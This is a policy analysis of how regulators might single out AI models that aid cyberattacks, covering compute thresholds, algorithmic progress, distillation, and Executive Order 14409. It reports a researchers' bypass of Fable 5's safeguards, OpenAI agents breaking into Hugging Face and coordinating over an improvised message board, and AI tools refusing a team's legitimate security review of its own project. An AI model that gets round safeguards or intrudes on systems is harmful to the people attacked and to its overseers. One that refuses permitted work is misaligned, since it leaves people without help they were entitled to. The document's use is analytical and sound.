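Outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. Nesov guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he tried to explain how the real figure could be about a quarter of that. The 10^27 estimate for Mythos rests on similar reasoning, so it could be too high by a similar factor. Even then, training Mythos would have taken about 2.5×10^26 operations, which is still above the threshold.

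One of Nesov's explanations is that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts the same toward the threshold in either format. A cluster that performs 0.8×10^26 operations in 16-bit format could perform 1.6×10^26 in 8-bit format in the same time. The developer's choice of number format could therefore determine which side of the threshold a model falls on without making much difference to what the model can do.

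The table combines these figures with the cyber results.

| Model | Training compute | Basis | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | Disclosed by Meta | No significant uplift in Meta's own trial |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Below 10^26 | Disclosed by Anthropic | Came out before any model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Above 10^26 | Estimated by Epoch AI | Came out before any model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles |
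| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Probably below 10^26 | Estimated by Nesov | Solved RAND's simulated attacks; 0 of 10 network takeovers |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Around 10^27 | Estimated | 6 of 10 network takeovers (later version) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | – | 34 of 226 objectives on real products |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | – | 86 of 226 objectives on real products |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Unknown | – | People using it scored more than twice as high in the trial by Yu and colleagues |
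| GLM-5.3 | Unknown | – | Level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier |

Two models released in February 2025 show that the threshold meant little when a model first crossed it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, was below 10^26 and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison 2025). Nothing suggests that Grok 3 was much better at hacking than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the low standard it was probably a false alarm.

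The strongest evidence for the threshold comes from the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview, which was probably trained with more than 10^26 operations, was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. Opus 4.6, which was probably trained with fewer, never did. If both estimates are right, the threshold happened to separate the Anthropic model that met the high standard that April from those that did not. This is only one comparison, and Mythos Preview was also newer, so better algorithms and data may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack soon afterwards, but OpenAI has not published its training compute.

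By the low standard, the threshold already missed some models. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved all the RAND attacks with almost no human guidance, and Nesov thinks Opus 4.6 was below the 10^26 threshold. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 very likely was too. A criminal with no technical training would have got most of the available help with those attacks from a model that was not singled out under US rules.

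Reinforcement learning is one reason a model's size and ability can diverge. Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan uses this pair to show that a limit on loss would stop the weaker model and let the stronger one through. A compute threshold set between the two would have the same effect if GPT-4.5 took more operations to train than o3. It quite likely did, since OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model when it came out.

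A compute threshold has one advantage over a limit on loss here, because its total can include the compute used for reinforcement learning. But it counts every operation equally, even if the model learns much more from one in reinforcement learning than from one in pretraining.

### How quickly 10^26 loses its meaning

Algorithmic progress means improvements in model design, training methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates how fast this progress is. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to compare models from different periods directly. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that scores every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, which allows two AI models to be compared even if they were never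 tested on the same benchmark.

The next step was to combine the capability scores with data on training compute and work out how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. Epoch AI, in its summary of the work, puts the result at around six times less training compute each year for the same capability. As a formula:

operations needed after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

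A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two years. At the rental prices in the earlier example, the cost would fall from roughly $140 million to about $4 million over those two years. If the same rate had held since Biden signed his order in October 2023, a model that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 4×10^23 in December 2026. A regulator would have had to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 200 to keep it at the same level of ability.

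That last calculation is rough. The sixfold figure is an average over general benchmarks, and the compute needed for hacking ability may have fallen faster or slower. The figure also depends on estimates of how much compute developers used. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind the newest models, as McCandlish says they did with Claude, the real rate is probably higher than sixfold. Some of the fall in training compute may also come from models that reason for longer when in use, which shifts part of the compute from training to inference.

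Other researchers have reached very different rates. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44 times in six years, or only 1.9 times a year. But even the largest run used one ten-millionth of the threshold's compute, and some improvements only help in large models. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning and anything that companies keep secret.

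At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year. It measures something slightly different. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. A critic on LessWrong objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That would make it easy for later models to be more efficient.

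The objection is a fair criticism of the rate for the whole field, but the catch-up rate still matters to a regulator. If the first company to reach a dangerous capability uses more compute than necessary, the next may need far less, and a threshold set to cover the first company's model will soon miss its imitators' models.

| Assumed yearly gain | 10^26 becomes, after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
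|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 5.3×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 | 3 years 8 months |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

The last column helps in judging Anthropic's proposal, made since June 2026, to lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. The company supported SB 53 with the higher threshold, which McCandlish now describes as a starting point. At the sixfold rate, the change would make up for 15 months of algorithmic progress. That would be a real improvement, but lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again in 2028.

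McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes that it trains its models more efficiently and so has more strong models between the two figures. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would cover more of its own models, although McCandlish can't know how many of its rivals' models the rule would also cover. The rule might still not cover some Claude models. Anthropic says that many took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, and the smallest might have taken less than 10^25.

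A lower threshold would also increase false alarms. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8×10^25 operations, would be well above it, but it gave no measurable uplift in 2024, so it is not much of a danger in 2026. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would at least exempt universities and small companies.

### Open-weight models and distillation

The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, so the benefits of algorithmic progress are not limited to a few careful companies. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was about level with the best closed models of early spring, when agents built on closed models were already solving the RAND attacks. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is therefore probably capable by the low standard.

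As far as is known, Z.ai has not disclosed how many operations it used to train the model. Chinese developers' budgets suggest that the number was below the threshold. Z.ai's rival MiniMax spent about as much on research compute in a whole year as one training run of 10^26 operations would cost. This is a guess, since budgets may have grown a lot since then, but a regulator who relied on the 10^26 threshold could easily have missed the best open-weight model for hacking.

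Whether ordinary algorithmic progress can explain such a small gap depends on which closed model GLM-5.3 has caught up with. At the sixfold annual rate, six to seven months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. If GLM-5.3 has caught up with Opus 4.6, which used less than 10^26 operations, about 4×10^25 might now be enough. If it has caught up with Mythos Preview, which used perhaps 10^27, a developer would still need around 4×10^26, and one that stayed below the threshold would have needed some other shortcut.

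Through distillation, a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's training without performing those operations. Training on the answers takes little compute. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens (an invented but plausible length), training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 1.6×10^22 operations, less than 1/6,000 of the threshold. MiniMax would also have needed a decent model to start from, but the operations used to train Claude would not have counted towards MiniMax's total.

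Distillation complicates a compute threshold because the original model may be above it while the copy is below. The original may also have a US developer who can refuse requests and close accounts, but the copy has no such protection once someone releases its weights. A single company's models may also be related in this way. Nesov speculates that Anthropic used Mythos 5 to help improve Opus 4.8.

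If AISLE is right that small open models can recognise the flaws Anthropic showcased, even quite small models may be able to do part of the work of finding flaws in software. In principle, an attacker could find new flaws by having a small model examine every piece of a program in turn, since it costs so little to run. But false alarms make this difficult. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions and only one contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly reports 1% of the harmless functions produces about 1,000 false alarms, while one that wrongly reports 0.01% produces about 10 (these rates are made up). Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms is consistent with this. A larger model may save an attacker weeks of checking even if a small one can recognise the same flaw.

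A weaker open-weight model can also be more useful than a stronger closed one because it refuses less. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* includes a letter from a developer whose team tried to review the security of its own open-source project. Tools using Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused the work; one stopped early and the other tried to switch to a weaker model. The team finished with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Attackers face the same choice, so a model above the threshold could give no additional help to those who can't get past its safeguards.

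### The arguments of 2024 against the evidence of 2026

The main arguments for and against compute thresholds date from 2024, when hardly any model had reached 10^26 operations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the best-known defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They wanted regulators to use an operation count as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and to base decisions about safeguards on better evidence, without claiming that the count could measure danger. They favoured compute because it is linked with capability and gives early warning, because outsiders can in principle check it, and because its cost means that the rules would mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply.

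Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued against thresholds in the same year. She said the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed number would soon be wrong. Smaller models were already beating much larger ones from a year or two before, thanks to better data and training, and techniques used after pretraining could add a lot of capability with little extra compute. She also thought regulators overestimated how well anyone could predict what a model of a given size could do. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to change over time and to be part of a wider measure of risk.

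The disclosures of December 2026 closely match Hooker's prediction that frontier models would become too efficient for a fixed threshold. Even among recent models from the same company, size now seems to make less difference than a few months of progress. Fable 5.2 has a larger base model than Opus 5.5 but scored only 2 points higher on Anthropic's index. Between June and November, the company's best released model improved by about 2 points every month.

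Scale still matters. Anthropic would hardly spend billions of dollars on compute in a single quarter if good ideas were enough. The company has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5×10^27 operations. If he is right, the strongest model of 2027 will be far above the threshold. The largest models may still be the most likely to have a new and dangerous ability, and the threshold would cover them.

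This supports a narrower form of Heim and Koessler's idea, in which a threshold can still warn officials that a company is about to train an unusually large model. Their claim that outsiders can check training compute looks weaker. Experienced observers misjudged Claude's training compute by a factor of about four, and the public learned the truth only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A law could require developers to disclose their totals, but inspectors would need access to the developers' records to verify them.

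A first filter also has to have a low miss rate, because the closer examination never reaches the models that it drops:

share of capable models found = share above the threshold × share of those that the tests recognise

If 40% of capable models are above the threshold, even perfect tests of the models above it will find only 40% of the capable ones. For Claude models released in 2026, the share of capable models above the threshold is below 50% if all of them are capable by the low standard, which is doubtful for the smallest. By the high standard, the share could be anywhere up to 100%, because the models that can take over networks may nearly all be versions of Mythos and Fable.

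Heim and Koessler recommended updating thresholds, so the US failure to do so is not really an argument against their proposal. But it is hard to see what schedule would work. As the largest runs grow, regulators will want to raise the threshold to avoid catching dozens of ordinary models. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would soon be around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations. At the same time, algorithmic progress lets a smaller run produce the same capability each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No single figure can meet both needs, and a regulator who doesn't know how much compute models actually used would be guessing at any adjustment.

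State laws partly avoid the problem because they use the threshold to select companies, and it would be strange for a company to write a safety framework that ignored all its smaller models. This works as long as every important developer trains at least one very large model. If Kaplan is right that a company could stay at the frontier without training one, a law that relies on the 10^26 threshold could miss that company altogether.

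California already has a way to correct this. Orrick notes that SB 53 makes the state's Department of Technology reassess the law every year as the technology changes. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November would go further by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

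## Defining covered models by tested cyber capability

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has security officials test how good a model is at hacking and designate it a "covered frontier model" if it does well enough. The order sets no compute threshold. Hacking ability is a much better thing to measure than training compute, but the test is classified and the White House has not published the rules for using it. Ten days after the signing, before the test was finished, the government told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. The dispute that followed was largely about how much one of those models would help attackers.

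### How a model becomes covered

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build the test. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three departments are only required to consult Commerce and NIST.

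The test has to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials have to set the level at which a model becomes covered. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets that level, rules on each model, or both. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets the sentence as referring to individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both jobs, and criticizes this because nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake.

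Developers take part voluntarily and can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a draft from May asked for at least 90 days' access before public release.

Designation has few legal consequences. Officials can examine the model if the developer agrees, but section 3 gives them no power to refuse a release, and section 3(c) expressly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The order also treats covered models as useful to defenders. Section 2 directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

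Section 4 separately directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This avoids a difficulty in Biden's 2023 clause, which required predicting how people might use a model.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

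### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework for developers by the August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not plan to publish it. The order makes the test secret but does not classify the framework, so officials chose to withhold it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

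Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to their account in another Axios *Scoop* (August 2026), a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and people from several agencies will review them. The models must stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

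Employees will also have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this is a rare restriction on how a company uses a model before release, the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But a restriction that begins shortly before launch is too late if staff have already used the model for months.

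The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, who thinks the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right that a scheme based on goodwill towards Washington has little influence over a Chinese company. But the exclusion also covers American developers who might have agreed to a review.

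Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and it doesn't appear to have come out since. By that date, officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to pause public reports of its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

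### How exact the test can be

The wording of the proposed cloud rule left unclear which models it covered. A test can settle this if officials fix the tasks, the conditions and the pass mark, because they can then check whether a model passes without having to argue about what it means to "aid or automate aspects of" an attack.

The test's conditions matter as much as its tasks. As AISI's results showed, a model could fail the NSA's test with a small token budget and pass with a larger one. Since attackers choose their own budgets, officials would have to test with as many tokens as a serious attacker might buy, and that number rises whenever prices fall. Someone could also make a model more capable after the test by building better tools around it, without retraining it.

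Chance also affects the result. Suppose a model passes if it takes over a simulated network in at least five of ten attempts (the real pass mark is secret). A model with a long-run success rate of 40% would still pass more than a third of such tests, and one with a rate of 60% would fail about a sixth. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, both error rates fall below 3%. A long run with Opus 4.6 on AISI's range cost roughly $80, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $8,000, which leaves little reason to rely on ten.

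To be exact, a rule also has to state which version of a model officials should test. Fable 5, which redirected hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, would have scored far lower than Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

The reported condition that a model be "state-of-the-art" is even less exact, because it depends on what other companies have built. Mythos Preview was clearly state-of-the-art in April 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was far better at long attacks, so a new closed model that only matched Mythos Preview might no longer qualify, even though it could take over the same networks. Excluding the new model may be reasonable if attackers can already use something equally good, since it would then add little. But the existence of a better model doesn't mean attackers can use it, because its developer may have kept it from the public.

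### What developers can know in advance

Even an exact test is of limited help to developers who can't see it. hightechir observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers can find out whether a model is covered only by approaching the government. Companies can run public hacking benchmarks themselves, but they would have to guess how the results translate into a classified score.

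De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review. Publishing the NSA's test would not be enough, because developers often can't tell whether a model would pass until they have trained it.

The order partly allows for this, since developers can ask about models "under development". But the reported preference for nearly finished models means a firm answer will probably come late, when a delay does the most harm. At the pace of progress in 2026, a company could lose its lead during a 30-day wait.

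### Reasons for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Models may memorise published tasks, and a developer could train a model to do well, or badly, on them. Publishing the most realistic tasks might also expose unfixed flaws or reveal which systems the NSA knows how to attack.

The government could still publish the framework. In September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to release it. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, which rarely agree about regulation.

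De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent, since the government has for decades published thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison is helpful, but it makes AI tests seem more clear-cut than they are. An exporter can read the length of an encryption key from a product's design, whereas a published category such as "automated cyber capabilities" would be nearly as vague as the wording Commerce proposed in 2024. Officials could make the category clearer by publishing sample tasks, the token budget and the pass mark while keeping the real tasks secret, much as an examination board does.

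Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, but outsiders with security clearances could check the work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Outside review would address the concern about an agency checking its own work, though it would not help a developer plan a release.

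### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026, but limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Anthropic received a government directive on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls.

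CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that day and left its other models running.

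Public information about the government's reasons comes largely from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic believed the officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the discovery to Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack.

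Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass, and that the disclosed findings gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". No tester had found a universal bypass, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. The company suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow bypass, so withdrawing models because of one would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

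On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 returned the next day, ending a 19-day shutdown. Some users soon complained that the new safeguards restricted ordinary coding and biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8, and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

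OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company didn't want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released the model broadly on July 9, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls now implicitly threaten any company that refuses to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, had reached much the same view in June. Both are probably right that the controls give companies an incentive to cooperate. But the legal basis for the shutdown was export controls, not the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409.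 Neither model had been through the new test, which officials were still building.

### A dispute over marginal uplift

Anthropic's defence was a claim about marginal uplift, the gain over an attacker's best alternative. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws just as easily, Fable 5's marginal uplift on that task was about zero, and removing the model did not hinder attackers. This is probably right for the task in the demonstration, because several public models could easily find minor, known flaws by June.

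Officials had reason to worry about harder tasks, where the model beneath the safeguards was stronger. In Irregular's test of long attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could use. Let *q* be the chance that a bypass keeps working throughout such an attack. If it fails, assume that the attacker is left with the abilities of Opus 4.8. The gain over using Opus 4.8 from the start is then:

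marginal uplift = *q* × (36.7% − 16.6%) ≈ *q* × 20 percentage points

A narrow bypass with a *q* of 5% would add one point, and a universal one with a *q* near 100% would add about 20 points. The gain would be smaller if another public model, such as GPT-5.5, did better than Opus 4.8 on these attacks.

On this reading, the two sides disagreed mainly about *q*. The demonstration could hardly settle that disagreement, because the safeguards may have let through only the easy flaws, or the researchers may not have tried anything harder. A better experiment would have used the same bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 could do and public models could not. Neither side seems to have published such an experiment.

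The bypass also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose approved users didn't need to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials may have had a separate concern about foreigners using the full model, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they explained it.

Anthropic's argument also has a weakness, because GPT-5.5 was not a harmless baseline. It had taken over AISI's simulated network. If every company can point to a rival's latest model, withdrawing a single model will never seem worthwhile, even when attackers would be much worse off without all of them. The government could have examined both companies' models under the same standard. It asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 but apparently left GPT-5.5 on sale.

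Banning access by nationality was a poor way to stop attackers, because it would have cut off a hospital's security team in Germany and left an American criminal with access. In practice, everyone lost access to the models, including defenders who were using them to look for flaws. The benefit is hard to see, since Anthropic had detected no attackers using either model.

The classified test would not have resolved this dispute. A high score would have shown that the underlying model was good at hacking, which Anthropic did not deny. Officials would still have needed to measure how well the safeguards worked and what attackers could already do with other models. Section 3 of the order does not require either measurement.

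### Other ways to choose models for review

Other designs make different trade-offs between missing capable models and catching harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 100 models in a year and 20 of them could help attackers a lot. Of those 20, 8 are above the compute threshold and 18 are above 10^25 operations. Of the 80 harmless models, 10 are above the compute threshold and 40 are above 10^25 operations. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of the capable models it is used on and 5% of the harmless ones.

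| Rule | Models tested | Capable models missed, of 20 | Harmless models caught, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26, no test | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Above 10^25, no test | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Above 10^26, then a test | 18 | About 13 | Fewer than 1 |
| Above 10^25, then a test | 58 | About 4 | 2 |
| Test every model | 100 | 2 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold, as Anthropic proposes for large developers, would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Developers could still predict whether the rule applied to them, but regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. De Mooy notes that the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would instead use the old threshold of 10^26.

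A compute threshold works better as a trigger for testing. De Mooy would use it this way, as "a screen, not a definition of risk". A large but harmless model would face no further duties after the test, so there would be fewer false alarms. Developers would also know before training that a model would be tested, even if they couldn't predict the result. The threshold would still miss capable models below it, and the test would miss a few more. In the example, the 10^25 threshold followed by a test catches twice as many capable models as the 10^26 threshold alone, with a fifth of the false alarms, but officials have to test 58 models. That may be too many for a small group of specialists with security clearances, especially if they repeat the test after every important change to a model, as De Mooy recommends.

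De Mooy also identifies a gap in any rule that assesses one model at a time. Agents can share information, divide up work and use each other's results. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had improvised a message board to do this. A test of a single agent might therefore underestimate what a group can do, however much compute went into training the model.

Regulators could instead select developers by size. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested reviewing companies that had spent at least $100 million on compute for training frontier models in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. It argued that a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date, because what a model can do increasingly depends on the tools around it and the compute used to run it. Selecting by company size would miss fewer capable models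 that were trained efficiently. It would cover all of Anthropic's models, including the many that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It would also cover many harmless models, because large companies release small models too, so officials would still need a test to separate the harmless models from the dangerous ones.

The models newly missed would come from small or frugal developers, and distillation makes this problem worse. Much could also depend on the wording. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, but only about $32 million of that went on final training runs, so it would exceed the $100 million figure only if experiments counted. Even then, a US law might not apply to it.

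Controls on users keep the model available but restrict who can use its most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic already does with Fable and Mythos. This can reduce the harm of wrongly classifying a model as dangerous, because most people keep access to most of it. But the errors then lie in deciding which users to trust. The controls let through a criminal with a stolen account, and they may block an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains important software.

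The quality of these controls depends on how officials and companies choose the users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, but nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would be fairer to defenders who need the strongest models. As of August, about 100 organisations had early access, De Mooy reports, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.
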